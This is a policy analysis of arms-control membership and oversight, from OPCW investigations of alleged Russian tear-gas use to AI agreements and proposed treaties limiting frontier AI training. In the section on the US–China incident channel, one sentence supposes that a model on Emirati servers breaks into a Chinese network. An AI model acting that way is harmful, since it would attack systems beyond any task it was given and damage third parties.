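In its report of 17 November 2026, Ukraine tried to link Russian forces to one attack, near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024. Quell (2026), in *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*, writes that investigators found a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel which they say shows a drone dropping the tear gas grenade. They also traced that type of grenade from a state-owned Russian factory to a military arsenal and on to units at the front, according to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*. OPCW staff gave technical help and confirmed that the investigators' methods met the organisation's standards, but this is weaker than endorsing the conclusion that Russian forces carried out the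 attack.

The figures for the total number of attacks are Ukraine's own. It counted about 4,600 by October 2024 and more than 14,000 by November 2026, with soldiers needing medical care in about 3,000 of them. If its counts are right, about two-thirds of the attacks came after the OPCW's first confirmation, so publicity has not stopped them. The claims about chloropicrin also come from governments. Korczynski (2026) repeated the allegation for Germany in March, in *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*, but the OPCW had confirmed only CS in its three visits to Ukraine.

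Russia rejects all of this. In TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*, Tarabrin accused Ukraine of using chloropicrin and riot-control agents itself. He later accused Ukraine's allies of covering this up. In July 2025 Russia asked the OPCW for a technical visit of its own. Eight months later the two sides were still discussing the legal and technical details.

The OPCW could in principle investigate who is responsible, as it did in Syria. But Arias told the Council that the members' 2018 decision had ordered such investigations only for Syria, and that members would have to decide on any other country case by case. On 25 November 2026, 34 states and the EU called for the OPCW to identify the perpetrators in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*. That is far fewer than the 82 votes for the Syrian decision,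 although some states that did not sign the appeal might still vote for an investigation.

Members have found it easier to keep Russia out of the OPCW's leadership. In November 2026, Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council. Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia fails for fourth consecutive time to secure seat* reports 117 votes for Poland, 111 for Estonia and 46 for Russia. Russia can still vote at the annual conference, a right Syria lost in 2021.

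### Laboratories for toxins and a dispute over investigations

The epibatidine finding came from laboratories belonging to Russia's accusers. The OPCW has a network of approved laboratories for ordinary chemical weapons, which it used for the samples from Ukraine, and in October 2026 its staff proposed a similar network for toxins. The Executive Council backed the proposal unanimously, according to the British delegation's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero). Russia had no seat on the Council, so it could not vote.

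The network will be hard to build. An expert group at the OPCW found that few laboratories are skilled in analysing both large and small toxin molecules, so it doubted that one network could handle the full range. The experts who followed up its work advised the OPCW to concentrate on nine toxins, seven of which are not on the convention's strictest schedule. One of the nine belongs to the group of mould toxins in the yellow rain allegation. A network prepared only for those nine would have missed the next case, which involved epibatidine.

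Better laboratories would also help the Secretary-General's Mechanism, the only standing international procedure for investigating an alleged attack with living agents. On 20 October 2026, Russia and 17 other states, including China and Iran, asked Secretary-General António Guterres to organise a review of the mechanism's rules. Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026) reports that the core procedures have not changed since the General Assembly approved them in 1990. All 18 states belong to the chemical convention, and all but Eritrea belong to the biological one.

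A review has some merit, because the procedures predate modern genetic sequencing and the OPCW itself, though experts updated the technical appendices in 2007. But it is also risky, because states might use it to add conditions. At present the Secretary-General can decide alone to investigate. If the Security Council had to approve, Russia could block an investigation. The Soviet Union opposed the Mechanism from the start, which gives other governments a reason to be suspicious. The Mechanism would have done little for Navalny even without new conditions, because the rules it enforces concern war, and investigators would have needed Russia's permission to visit the prison.

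### Oversight in 128 treaties

Russia's record raises the question of how many arms-control treaties provide any way to catch a member that cheats. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 in a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University. They sorted the agreements into four levels of oversight, from strongest to weakest: an independent body checks what states report, states report on themselves, states can only consult one another, and no oversight. The largest group, nearly 40% of the agreements (about 50), has no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

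These figures come from a two-day research event in April 2026, and some of the classification looks loose. The article counts the American–Soviet SALT agreements of the 1970s among those with independent inspection, although each side checked the other mainly with its own satellites. According to one heading, 40% of regulated weapons have no oversight, but the figure is a share of agreements. Some weapons, such as toxins, fall under both a strict treaty and a weak one, so the share of weapons without any oversight may be smaller.

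If a treaty has no oversight, full membership would mean only that every state had promised to comply. The Soviet Union had made that promise when it built Biopreparat. Russia's chemical stockpile is the best evidence that membership can achieve more. Russia joined a treaty with inspectors and destroyed 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons under their supervision, but it has never admitted a foreign inspector to its military biological laboratories. The comparison is imperfect because Russia in the 1990s was weaker and friendlier to the West than the Soviet Union had been, and foreign governments paid for part of the destruction. Still, inspection explains the difference better than membership does, and membership matters largely because it is how inspectors usually get in.

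Differences in treaty membership explain very little about the Salisbury poisoning, Navalny's death or the use of tear gas in the trenches in Ukraine. The two poisonings needed amounts small enough to hide, and police forces may legally own tear gas. Russia also has nuclear weapons and a veto on the Security Council, so it can bear the consequences of being caught more easily than most other members could.

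## Who belongs to the existing agreements on AI

No treaty in force in December 2026 limits frontier AI. Governments therefore cannot yet stay outside such a treaty or violate it, as Western governments accuse Russia of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The nearest thing to one is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, including to states outside Europe. It takes effect once five parties have ratified it, at least three of them Council of Europe members, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The Dutch government's record, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 20 states and the EU as signatories in late October 2026. Only the EU had ratified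 it, on 15 May. The convention still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member.

According to the Council of Europe, the convention would require members to assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to give people a way to challenge decisions made with these systems. A member's authorities could ban particular uses, but the convention itself bans none. Even in force, it would not limit how capable a model may be or how much computation may go into training it.

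The EU's AI Act regulates frontier models, but it is EU legislation, not an agreement that other states can join. Since August 2025 it has required companies that offer the most capable models in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Companies may still train models above that threshold, but they have more duties when they do.

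Older treaties also apply to what people do with AI. A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that used an AI model to design a nerve agent for an attack would violate the convention, just as it would if its chemists had designed the agent without AI.

### Eight states and six sets of agreements

The table shows where eight states stand. "Endorsed" means that a government formally supported a text that is not legally binding. The military column covers the summits on military AI in The Hague (2023), Seoul (2024) and A Coruña (2026). The next column covers the general AI summits at Bletchley Park in England (2023), in Seoul (2024, separate from the military summit), in Paris (2025) and in New Delhi (2026). The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

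| State | Council of Europe convention | US-led declaration on military AI (2023) | Military AI summits | General AI summits | UN talks on autonomous weapons | US–China AI dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Binding?** | yes, once in force | no | no | no | the 1980 convention is, but has no rules specific to these weapons | no |
| United States | signed | endorsed | endorsed The Hague and Seoul, refused A Coruña | endorsed all but Paris, which it refused | member, opposed a binding mandate | joined |
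| China | not signed | not endorsed | endorsed The Hague only, refused A Coruña | endorsed all but Seoul | member | joined |
| Russia | not signed | not endorsed | none endorsed | endorsed New Delhi only | member, opposed a binding mandate | not included |
| United Kingdom | signed | endorsed | endorsed all three | endorsed all but Paris, which it refused | member | not included |
| France | covered through the EU, which has ratified | endorsed | endorsed all three | endorsed all four | member | not included |
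| India | not signed | not endorsed | none endorsed | endorsed all four | member | not included |
| Israel | signed | endorsed | none endorsed | endorsed Bletchley and Seoul, probably New Delhi, not Paris | member, opposed a binding mandate | not included |
| United Arab Emirates | not signed | not endorsed | uncertain | endorsed the first three, probably New Delhi | member | not included |

A few entries are uncertain, partly because governments sometimes add their names to a summit text weeks after the meeting. The 2024 Seoul summit on general AI also produced two texts. India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates endorsed only the ministers' statement, and China attended but endorsed neither.

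France is the only one of the eight to have accepted every text open to it, either directly or through the EU. The United States and China have both endorsed the texts from The Hague, Bletchley and New Delhi, which require little of the countries that endorse them. American participation has changed with the administration. The Biden administration launched the military declaration and signed the Council of Europe convention. The Trump administration refused the Paris and A Coruña texts but endorsed the one from New Delhi.

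Agreements on AI with more members have tended to contain weaker commitments. Almost 90 governments and organisations joined the New Delhi declaration, a set of voluntary aims mostly about access to AI and its economic benefits. Two weeks earlier, at A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed a set of 20 principles for military AI. Those principles were also not binding, so some governments evidently object to specific commitments on military AI even when nobody can enforce them.

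### What the Council of Europe convention leaves out

Article 3 of the convention contains three exclusions. In the text published by the Council of Europe, members "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, though they may choose to do so. This exclusion rests on the understanding that such activities respect international law, including human rights law. The second exclusion covers research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The third covers matters of national defence, which "do not fall within the scope" of the convention at all.

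A memorandum on the EU Monitor website traces the defence exclusion to the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949, which keeps national defence out of the organisation's work. Drafters who wanted to regulate military uses of AI would have needed another organisation. So the exclusion doesn't show that any particular government demanded freedom to use AI in war, although several were surely content with the result.

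Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), an article on an international law blog, calls the national security exclusion a "blanket exemption". That is slightly overstated, given the condition about international law. The article also points to the convention's explanatory report, under which the exclusion applies regardless of the type of body carrying out the activity. A private company working for an intelligence service would then be exempt to the same extent as the service itself. But according to its own opening, the explanatory report, published by the Council of Europe (2024), is not an authoritative interpretation, so a court could read the exclusion more narrowly.

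The AI Act has a matching gap. It does not cover systems used exclusively for national security, regardless of who uses them, according to a proposal for an EU decision published on EU Monitor. It also excludes systems used exclusively for military and defence purposes. The proposal adds that national security remains the sole responsibility of each EU country. The EU's ratification therefore brings in French hospitals and employers, but not the French army or intelligence services.

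Each member also chooses whether to apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or to deal with them through "other appropriate measures". Norway has declared that it will apply the principles directly, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. Two members could therefore have different rules for the same company.

### Military texts and general-purpose models

The US-led declaration of 2023 covers much of what the Council of Europe convention omits. Nearly 60 states have endorsed it. They agree that their armed forces should test AI systems, train the people who use them, review whether new weapons are lawful, and have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses of AI. The declaration applies to military AI in general, not only to weapons.

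But the declaration fits frontier models badly. The endorsing states agree that each military AI system should have explicit, well-defined uses and that engineers should design it for those uses. A general-purpose model has no such defined uses. The same model can summarise intelligence reports, write code and suggest targets, and the company that trained it may not know which of these an army has in mind. An army could meet the standard by defining the use of each application it builds on the model, but that would leave the model's training to the company. The declaration contains no commitments on how companies train models, who may obtain them or what happens if someone steals one.

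The UN talks cover a narrower subject, autonomous weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes an autonomous weapon as one that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. Some autonomous weapons use no AI. A frontier model that ranks possible targets for an officer to approve is not an autonomous weapon, even if the officer approves nearly everything it suggests.

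The 1980 convention is a framework with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons. Each protocol binds only the states that accept it. A future protocol on autonomous weapons would therefore have its own membership, probably smaller than the convention's 128 states.

A week of talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate such a protocol as binding law. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, and decisions need consensus. The members gave a group of government experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who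 called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding text was still possible. The Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations the month before.

Those states could negotiate elsewhere without the objectors. Governments did this with landmines in the 1990s, when members of the same convention could agree only on restrictions. A group of states left the consensus process and concluded a complete ban in 1997. Most states joined it, but the United States, Russia, China and India never did. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the mine ban, citing the threat from Russia. Their withdrawals show that an armed non-member can cause members to leave, though Russia's invasion of Ukraine probably mattered more than its position outside the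 treaty. No state has left the biological or chemical convention in this way.

Meanwhile, the law of war applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others. Armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions to protect them. A dedicated protocol would add specific bans, for example on weapons whose effects nobody can predict, so states would no longer have to argue about each attack afterwards.

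### A company's model, an army and a third state

Suppose that a company in California trains a general-purpose model. The model runs on servers in the United Arab Emirates, and the British army uses it to identify targets, which officers then approve. Suppose also that the Council of Europe convention is in force and that the United States and Britain have ratified it, so that the agreements have the best chance of applying.

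The convention mostly does not cover the training, because the model is not yet available for use. If the company later offers the model to ordinary customers, the American government has duties under the convention but may choose how to meet them. If the company also offers the model in the EU, the AI Act applies to the company there. The Act would not cover a separate version made only for the British army.

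The army's use is a matter of national defence, so the convention does not apply to it. The company's staff being civilians would not change this, because the exclusion depends on the activity. Britain has endorsed the US-led declaration, so it has a political commitment to test the system and train its officers. The UN talks on autonomous weapons do not concern this system as long as officers approve each strike. If the army removed that step, the talks would concern it, but Britain would not be breaking a protocol because none exists yet. In either case, Britain remains responsible under the law of war for every attack.

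The Emirates have joined none of the texts that might matter for the servers, apart from the general summit declarations. Their government can regulate the data centre under its own law, but no AI treaty obliges it to report what runs there or gives another state a right to ask. American law may do more, because the United States controls exports of advanced chips and can attach conditions to their use abroad. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that President Trump has said he will not allow American companies to build data centres outside the country. Such a ban could end the arrangement, but a later president could lift it without consulting anyone.

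Even if the Emirates and every other state joined the convention, it would not cover the army's use, because it excludes defence. It would cover a Norwegian hospital's use of the same model on the same servers once Norway had ratified. The mismatch in membership is a smaller problem than the defence exclusion. As a non-member, the Emirates would have no duties under the convention even for a civilian service they hosted.

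### Promises without legal force

The rules about treaties and non-members do not apply to the summit declarations. If two states have endorsed the Bletchley declaration and a third has not, the declaration gives none of them a legal duty to the others. The United States broke no promise by refusing the Paris text, and it needed no withdrawal procedure to move away from the approach it had supported at Bletchley. A signatory of the Council of Europe convention is slightly more constrained, since it should not act to defeat a treaty that it may still ratify.

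Differences in who endorses non-binding texts can still change what governments expect of one another. When a state endorses a principle, its critics can quote the principle back to it, and officials at home can use it to argue for better testing. Refusals can also inform other governments. When Britain refused to endorse the Paris text, it said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal with harder questions of national security, which showed what Britain would want from the next text. China's decision to endorse the military text of 2023 but not those of 2024 and 2026 is harder to interpret, because both the texts and the political circumstances differed.

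The US–China dialogue is based on parallel announcements, both of which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. In September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both statements describe exchanges about risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the two sides also expected to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

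The incident channel is the most practical part, and much of it is undecided. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), published two days before Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, pointed out that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said that both governments would first need to make large AI companies report serious incidents at home, and then agree how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. In the example above, if the model on the Emirati servers broke into a Chinese network, Washington could warn Beijing only if it had heard about the problem. Neither Britain nor the Emirates is part of the channel.

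The two governments gave different accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports Bessent as saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The Chinese state agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had called on both countries to keep AI under human control, a broader and vaguer aim. The next day Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, without saying what they would be. The two countries had already agreed in November 2024, under President Biden, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement was not binding either, but both sides described it in similar words.

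Agreements with companies are even further from a treaty. In September 2026 Trump and six American technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, described in AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. It binds no state, including the United States. Companies can also take part where their governments do not. At the 2024 Seoul summit, the Chinese developer Zhipu joined 15 other companies in a set of safety commitments, though China endorsed neither of the governments' texts.

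### One institution or several

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, draws on the history of trade, environmental and arms-control bodies to examine whether a single organisation should replace this collection. They found two main advantages in a central body. It would have more political weight against other powerful institutions, and it would cost less to take part in. A small foreign ministry that wants a say on AI today has to follow meetings in Strasbourg, Geneva and New York, as well as two series of summits that move from city to city, and states that cannot afford this leave the decisions to others.

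The three authors' arguments against centralisation start with the difficulty of designing a central body well. Negotiators may need many years to create it, and AI may have changed by the time they finish. Important states may refuse to join if the rules are strict, but rules loose enough for everyone to accept may achieve little. Governments may also find a poor design hard to replace, so the authors warned that locking in one inadequate institution could be worse than having several. They were undecided about states choosing whichever forum suits them. A central body might prevent that, but a choice of forums also lets willing states get around a deadlock, as the landmine campaigners did.

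They expected governance to stay fragmented for the time being, and it has. Every AI text in the table dates from after their paper. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly took a step toward more central governance by setting up a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue among governments, but neither can make rules or inspect anything. The United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, to bring governance together, but it could divide governance further if it attracts mainly China's partners.

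The autonomous weapons talks support the warning about slowness. Governments have discussed these weapons under the 1980 convention for more than ten years without agreeing on binding rules, in a forum that includes all eight states in the table. The Bletchley summit produced a declaration within months, but only because the declaration contained no legal commitments. Neither approach has produced a limit on frontier AI. The governments that have blocked binding rules in one forum would also have seats in a central body, so merging the forums would not remove their objections.

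Centralisation could help more with the split between civilian and military uses. The Council of Europe's statute bars it from regulating defence, and the diplomats in Geneva have a mandate only for weapons, yet the same general-purpose model can be used in both fields without modification. A body with a mandate for both could assess what a model can do before considering who will use it. However, its founders would have to persuade governments to discuss their armed forces there, which might keep out the states that matter most.

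In November 2026 the European Parliament called for an international agreement on technologies with global security implications. The agreement would be modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with the EU in a leading role. The resolution, mainly about AI in government, passed by 405 votes to 133, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. The Parliament cannot open treaty negotiations itself. France, the EU's only nuclear power, would also have to agree to any part of the treaty that affected its national security.

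## Proposed treaties on frontier AI and the states outside them

Researchers have drafted several treaties that would limit frontier AI, but no government has adopted any of them. Three of the drafts differ in how they treat states that refuse to join.

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute believes that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every kind of thinking, could kill everyone. The draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the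 site. Members would also ban research that makes training much more efficient. Within 120 days they would place every large group of AI chips in declared data centres open to inspection. A group counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. He models it on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may export nuclear material only to places under international safeguards. States that supply advanced AI chips would not sell large numbers of them to any country that had not accepted safeguards on frontier AI. A new International AI Agency would develop the safeguards and check compliance. Members could keep training more capable models if the risks were acceptable.

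In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks how such an agreement should end. Finke assumes an agreement with a training limit like Scher's, with the NATO states and China as members and some less capable states outside. It would run for five years while a new organisation worked out when it would be safe to raise the limit.

| | Scher and colleagues | Belfield | Finke |
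|---|---|---|---|
| Expected members | United States and China first, then as many states as possible | United States and allies, China probably outside | NATO states and China |
| Main restriction | ceiling on training, ban on some research | safeguards on frontier training | ceiling on training |
| Treatment of non-members | normally no chips; sanctions, sabotage or force if they try to build superintelligence | no large chip sales until they accept safeguards | pressure to join |
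| Price of leaving | 12 months' notice and loss of all large chip clusters | loss of access to new chips | 4 months' notice |

### Duties toward non-members

Members of the Geneva Protocol could keep their promise to each other and still gas a non-member. But if the United States promises China that it will not train a model above a certain limit, Brazil gets the same benefit, whether or not it has joined the treaty. The Protocol's main weakness, that its obligations applied only between members, therefore hardly matters for the central promise in the Scher and Finke proposals.

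Differences in membership could matter for what states do with the AI models they already have. Scher and colleagues sketch a first stage in which the United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks and election systems. They do not specify whether the promise would protect other countries. If the two governments made it only to each other, an attack on Brazil's power grid would not break it. Negotiators could avoid this by making the promise unconditional, like the prohibitions in the biological and chemical weapons conventions.

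The same draft would let a member sabotage the systems, seize the chips or bomb the data centres of any state, including a non-member, if there is credible evidence that the state is trying to build superintelligence. Members should normally try sanctions and the UN Security Council first. They would agree not to treat such an attack as aggression, but under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention that agreement does not bind a non-member, which could regard the bombing as an act of war.

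Scher and colleagues base these powers on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That is a weak basis, because Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about whether a state may act even against an imminent attack. A training run is much further from an armed attack than an imminent attack is. A Security Council resolution, like the one that ordered Iraq to disarm in 1991, would be a firmer basis. The United States and China would presumably not veto a resolution to enforce their own agreement, but Russia might.

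Belfield's agreement mostly avoids the problem. A state does not need a buyer's consent to withhold its own chips, and world trade rules make an exception for security. Refusing a sale is also much less likely to start a war.

### A limit on training but not on use

Governments banned biological weapons before chemical ones because that was easier, and Scher and colleagues propose limiting the training of AI models but not their use for a similar reason. Inspectors can tell more easily whether somebody is training a new model than whether somebody is using an existing one dangerously. Companies could therefore keep running their existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had exceeded the proposed ceiling by mid-2025, but could use at most 10²³ operations to retrain them.

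In 1969 the Soviet Union warned that a ban on one kind of weapon could speed up work on the other, and a ceiling on training could have a similar effect. Developers can often get better results from a finished model by giving it better instructions or more computing time for each answer, and the ceiling would not cover either method. The coalition's technical staff could test models and lower the ceiling if they found worrying progress, but a lower ceiling would not remove a model already in use.

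Scher and colleagues accept that if a model can cause a catastrophe through use alone, members would also have to control its use, with more intrusive checks. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence. Models have improved considerably since then, so the case for leaving their use uncontrolled is weaker.

This gap exists even if every state joins, but non-members make it worse. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can be copied, so a non-member can run a copied model without training one. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the proposal, adds in a separate defence of it that a non-member might train a model more capable than any available in member states.

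The other two proposals differ on this point. Finke expects the use of AI to remain unrestricted during the agreement, and treats a lack of accidents as weak evidence that members could safely raise the limit. Belfield would eventually let national regulators block the release of models that fail independent tests. Withholding chips would also restrict use abroad, since running a frontier model for millions of customers takes many of the same chips as training it. But running a few copies for a cyberattack takes far fewer.

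### Data centres in a non-member state

If the United Arab Emirates stayed outside the coalition that Scher and colleagues propose, its data centres would go uninspected, as North Korea's chemical plants do, and members would have to rely on satellites, spies and informants. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 H100 chips. They are unsure about a site with 1,000, and they expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

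By their figures, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ training operations, and 1,000 would need about 12 days at the same efficiency. Intelligence services might miss a site with 1,000 H100s, so spying alone cannot ensure that banned training runs are detected.

The proposal relies more on keeping chips out of non-member states. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects the chips already there to lose their value as they wear out and newer ones appear. Members would also bar their citizens and companies from funding, hosting or assisting banned research anywhere. If the United States joined and the United Arab Emirates did not, a Californian company could not legally move banned research to Abu Dhabi, but an Emirati company could still use the chips it already had.

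An Emirati company could also rent computing power over the internet from a data centre in a member state. Scher and colleagues would allow this at first, because inspectors at the data centre could check what the chips were doing. This is probably the proposals' best answer to an inspection gap, since the outsider's work would run where inspectors already are. It works only if inspectors can recognise a training run. For now they would need to be on site, because the chips' owners could probably get around remote monitoring.

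Belfield proposes building some of the checks into the chips. A chip would have to answer a coded signal, and its response time would show roughly where it was. Another component could make the chip stop working unless the supplier kept renewing its permission. An OPCW inspector has no comparable way to follow a chemical into a non-member state. But suppliers would have to add these features before selling the chips. Scher and colleagues, relying on a 2024 estimate, expect it to take another two to five years to develop versions secure enough to resist a government. A non-member would have no reason to return its older chips for an upgrade.

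This also requires suppliers to act together. Belfield argues that they would not want to supply a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI companies by not regulating them. But China's sales of restricted chemicals to Taiwan show how one supplier that interprets the rules differently can undo a ban. In 2024 Belfield thought China was years, if not decades, from making advanced AI chips without foreign help. A year later Scher and colleagues described an emerging Chinese supply chain that already produced some notable chips. If China stays outside the Secure Chips Agreement, as Belfield expects, other non-members may eventually be able to buy chips from it.

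Taiwan has the opposite problem. It makes most of the world's AI chips, but China is very unlikely to accept it as a member state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, under which Taiwan admits inspectors through an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency and the United States. That would let Taiwan prove its compliance, which it has never been able to do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. However, the draft requires the coalition's Executive Council to agree unanimously to any transfer of chip-making machines, even between members, and the council would initially consist of only the United States and China. Taiwan's factories depend on imported machines, so China could hold the factories back by refusing its consent.

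### Chips and military secrets as conditions for joining

The Secure Chips Agreement is a form of linkage, because a state gets chips only if it accepts safeguards. It has a better chance of working than Egypt's attempt to trade chemical disarmament for Israeli nuclear disarmament, because the suppliers control what they are offering and can deliver it as soon as a state complies. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a state that holds out falls further behind.

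China can hold out more easily because it makes some of its own chips. It could refuse to discuss AI safeguards until the United States lifts its export controls, while the United States refuses to lift them until China accepts safeguards. Belfield lists China's objections to the controls among the reasons it would probably stay out of the new agency. He responds that the agreement would at least give China a way to get the controls relaxed, which it did not have when he wrote.

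Scher and colleagues would settle both matters in one treaty. Members could normally sell chips to each other, which would give China something it wants on the day it joins. But the treaty would also let the United States block sales of chip-making machines to China. Scher and colleagues include this rule because a member could build up its own chip industry and then leave. China might still see it as the old export controls in a new form.

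Military AI could be another obstacle to agreement. The Council of Europe convention excludes national defence, but a ceiling on training would be useless if armies could ignore it. Scher and colleagues would therefore include military data centres, with less intrusive checks than elsewhere, though they admit other members might find this unfair. A government that already opposes binding rules on autonomous weapons could refuse to join, or offer to join in return for concessions in the talks on those weapons. None of the three proposals explains how to prevent this, and Finke assumes that the NATO states and China have already agreed.

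### How much notice a member should give

Finke considers a case where a non-member makes members want to leave. A country that was well behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre for them. Members need to be free of the limit before the newcomer can overtake them. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about 4 months, and the fastest planned build of a much larger, one-gigawatt centre is 12 months. Finke uses the shorter time and recommends 4 months' notice of withdrawal, which is among the shortest third in a survey of 86 international agreements.

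The recommendation leaves no room for delay. If members give notice on the day construction starts, they are free on the day the data centre opens. In practice they would need time to notice the construction and argue about what it meant. On the other hand, they might have a lead in skill and know-how, so that the newcomer would still be behind when its data centre opened. The members' safety margin in months is then:

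margin = construction time + members' lead − delay before giving notice − notice period

The table assumes a delay of 2 months and a notice period of 4. It also assumes that members have data centres ready and that training takes both sides the same amount of time. A negative number means the newcomer catches up while members are still bound by the limit.

| Construction time | No lead | 3-month lead | 7-month lead |
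|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | −4 | −1 | +3 |
| 4 months | −2 | +1 | +5 |
| 8 months | +2 | +5 | +9 |
| 12 months | +6 | +9 | +13 |

Finke puts the American lead over China at seven months. With that lead, members are safe in every row. With no lead, they are not safe if construction takes less than six months. A notice period of 12 months would lower every number by eight, leaving only three of the twelve cases positive.

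The members' lead may not last. If members stopped all research on better training methods and a non-member continued at the pace members had kept before, a seven-month lead would disappear in seven months. A ceiling on training alone carries less of this risk, because members could still improve their methods and data. But a member that sees its lead shrinking has a reason to give notice of withdrawal before any construction starts, and other members might then do the same.

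Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must give up or disable all its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making machines while inspectors watch. After it leaves, other states may attack its facilities if it tries to build superintelligence. Leaving would therefore not help a member outrun a newcomer. Members are supposed to stop the newcomer, by force if necessary.

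This might work against a small country. It is hard to imagine the United States or China handing over its chips after deciding that its supreme interests were in danger, and nobody could safely force either to. The authors themselves point to North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

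If no outsider were able to build frontier AI, Finke would drop the right to withdraw. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, members usually cannot leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause. Article 62 makes an exception for a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks the rise of a capable non-member would be a likely example. But the exception covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and a government would struggle to claim this about a danger that researchers had discussed in print before the negotiations began.

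### Five departures from the Mine Ban Treaty

The best recent evidence about how states leave treaties comes from the five that left the Mine Ban Treaty, which requires six months' notice. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, and each left six months later.

All five governments named Russia as the danger, but mostly because of its army rather than its absence from the mine ban treaty. When the Polish and Baltic defence ministers recommended leaving the treaty in March 2025, they cited the growing military threat to NATO countries that border Russia and Belarus. Belarus has been a member since 2003. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, came closer to blaming the difference in membership when he said in June 2025 that Russia was not a member and used landmines ruthlessly.

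The dates also suggest that the mismatch in membership did not by itself cause the five states to leave. They joined the treaty between 2003 and 2012, when Russia was already outside it, and began to leave only after Russia had invaded Ukraine and laid mines there on a huge scale. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed. If Russia had joined the treaty and then used mines in Ukraine anyway, the five would probably still have left.

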